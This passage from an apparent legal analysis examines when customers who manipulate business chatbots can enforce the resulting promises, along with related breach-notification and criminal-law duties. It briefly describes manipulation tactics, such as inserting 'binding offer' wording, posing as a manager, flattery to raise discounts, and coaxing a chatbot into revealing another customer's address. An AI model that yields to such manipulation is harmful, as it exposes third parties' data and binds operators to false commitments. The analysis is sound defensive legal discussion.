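Reliance is reasonable if an ordinary person in the customer's position would have believed the statement and acted on it. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, the taskforce's draft opinion listed circumstances that could matter, including whether it was clear that the customer was talking to a chatbot and whether the chatbot was well known to make things up. A customer who deliberately got the chatbot to make the false statement has an even weaker claim, because they knew it came from their own efforts and not from a decision by the company.

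A unilateral mistake occurs when only one side of a contract was wrong about something important. The contract usually stands, because businesses could otherwise escape any bad bargain by claiming an error. But the mistaken side can often avoid the contract if the other side knew of the mistake. In a 1939 English case, a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound that it had meant as a price per piece. The court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have realised the error. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, also allows the mistaken side to avoid the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or was at fault in causing it, provided the mistaken side did not bear the risk of the error.

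The claim to a one-dollar Tahoe fails on every point. Nobody could reasonably believe that a dealer would sell a new SUV for a dollar. Bakke had written the sentence declaring the offer binding, so it was not evidence that the dealership had authorized its chatbot to make such offers. He paid nothing, and he had caused any mistake the dealership made.

The British discount is a closer case, because shops do hand out codes and occasionally cut prices by 80%. A customer who ordered straight away after being given the first code, for 25% off, without asking for it would have a respectable argument. This customer reportedly kept going until the discount reached 80%, then saw the checkout reject the code and ordered anyway. The rejection made it hard to believe that the shop had approved the discount. The shop could also argue that it never accepted the order, since an online order is often only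 an offer to buy. The deposit gives the customer some support against that argument, depending on the shop's terms.

Most chatbot promises are much more believable than either of these. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) describes a hypothetical shop chatbot that wrongly tells customers they qualify for free international shipping. Many shops offer this, so customers would have no reason to suspect a mistake. A manipulator who asked for something equally modest would be in a stronger position than Bakke, at least until the shop read the transcript and saw the manipulation.

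A chat transcript can decide the case for either side. In March 2026, Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, rejected a customer's claim for €8,159.66 over advice from the bank Bunq's chatbot (Kifid, 2026). She said the chatbot had not warned her about a limit on withdrawals from her savings account, but the log showed it had told her she had two withdrawals left that month. In a manipulation case, the log would contain both the chatbot's promise and the messages that produced it. An operator that deletes its logs might be left with only the customer's screenshot of the promise.

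### Haggling and deals that businesses honoured

Pushing for a better price is lawful and is not necessarily manipulation. In the Toronto BMW case of June 2026, the chatbot's offer for Zack Giacomelli's car was exactly what he still owed on it, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The dealership explained that the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. It reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

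If the case had gone to court, the dealership could have argued that an offer matching the loan to the cent should have made Giacomelli suspicious. But he had not caused the error, and a dealer might choose to pay off a customer's loan to get the car. His own figure of C$28,000 would have been harder to enforce, because the chatbot called it "reasonable," which is not clearly an acceptance. The Miami Herald (2026) noted that the independent dealership was responsible, not the carmaker.

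KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes a similar dispute in Utah. Robert Brown turned down a home warranty company's first offer for his failing air conditioner and asked for the maximum payout of $3,000. The chatbot agreed, but the company later refused to pay. Brown's claim looked strong because he had made an ordinary counteroffer under a contract that allowed cash payments, and he thought he was talking to a person. The head of the state's consumer protection agency told KSL that blaming the chatbot would not excuse deceptive practices. The company paid after KSL contacted it.

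Both businesses gave in under press attention, without a ruling, so the cases show little about what the law requires. They do suggest that an honest customer who is promised something plausible has a good chance of getting it. Seeking publicity would be riskier for a manipulator, because the company could publish the rest of the conversation.

### After a chatbot has disclosed personal data

A manipulator's dishonesty may free a shop from a promise to that person, but it does not remove the shop's duties to others. If someone talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's address, the shop still has a duty to protect that customer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, unauthorised disclosure is a personal data breach if it results from a failure of security, even if nobody broke into the shop's systems.

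Once the operator becomes aware of a breach, it normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it need not report. A supplier that runs the chatbot for the operator must promptly tell the operator about any breach. The UK has kept essentially the same rules. In the United States, the duties come mostly from state laws, such as those under which Meta notified attorneys general about the Instagram takeovers.

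The deadline makes logs of tool calls valuable. Without them, an operator that receives a screenshot of an apparent leak may report a breach that never happened or miss a real one. A leaked system prompt triggers none of these duties if it contains no personal data.

Reporting a breach quickly does not excuse weak security. The GDPR requires protection appropriate to the risk. Dutch regulators have warned that hackers could obtain personal data through chatbots on poorly secured websites, according to BZ's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots*. An operator would struggle to call its protection appropriate if its chatbot could look up any customer, with only an instruction in the prompt to prevent this. Published tests have repeatedly shown that such instructions fail.

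### When manipulation may be a crime

Fraud generally requires a dishonest falsehood and an intention to gain something or cause a loss. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a system that responds without human involvement, so lying to a chatbot can be fraud even if the lie fails. The US wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property through false pretences over interstate communications, which would include many online chats.

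The customer who invented an earlier report about her £240 coffee machine fits this description well, because she made a false statement of fact to get money she was not owed. Fraser also made a false statement when he posed as a manager of the Chevrolet dealership, but he seems to have done it as a joke rather than to get a car. The British customer is harder to classify. Asking for a bigger discount is not fraud, but English law treats a lie about one's own state of mind as a false statement, so feigned admiration could technically count. However, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the admiration was feigned, or that it was dishonest in the legal sense.

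Laws on computer access apply most clearly when the customer obtains data or control of an account. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence for someone to make a computer perform a function in order to gain access they know is unauthorised. This could cover a person who persuades a chatbot to retrieve a stranger's records, even though the chatbot itself has permission to read them. Talking a chatbot into a discount involves no unauthorised access.

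The US position is less certain. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access to a computer when they obtain information from areas that are off limits to them. It did not decide whether a written rule can put an area off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier. This matters for customer service chatbots because a system prompt is a written rule that also affects how the software behaves. A customer who gets past a failed authorisation check would be easier to prosecute than one who talks a model out of an instruction.

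The Instagram attackers would have the weakest defence under either kind of law. They claimed accounts they knew belonged to other people, and many did so to sell the usernames. Anthropic's staff and the newsroom's reporters had permission to try to fool the vending machine. A researcher who tests a stranger's chatbot without permission does not have that protection, even if they intend to report a flaw.
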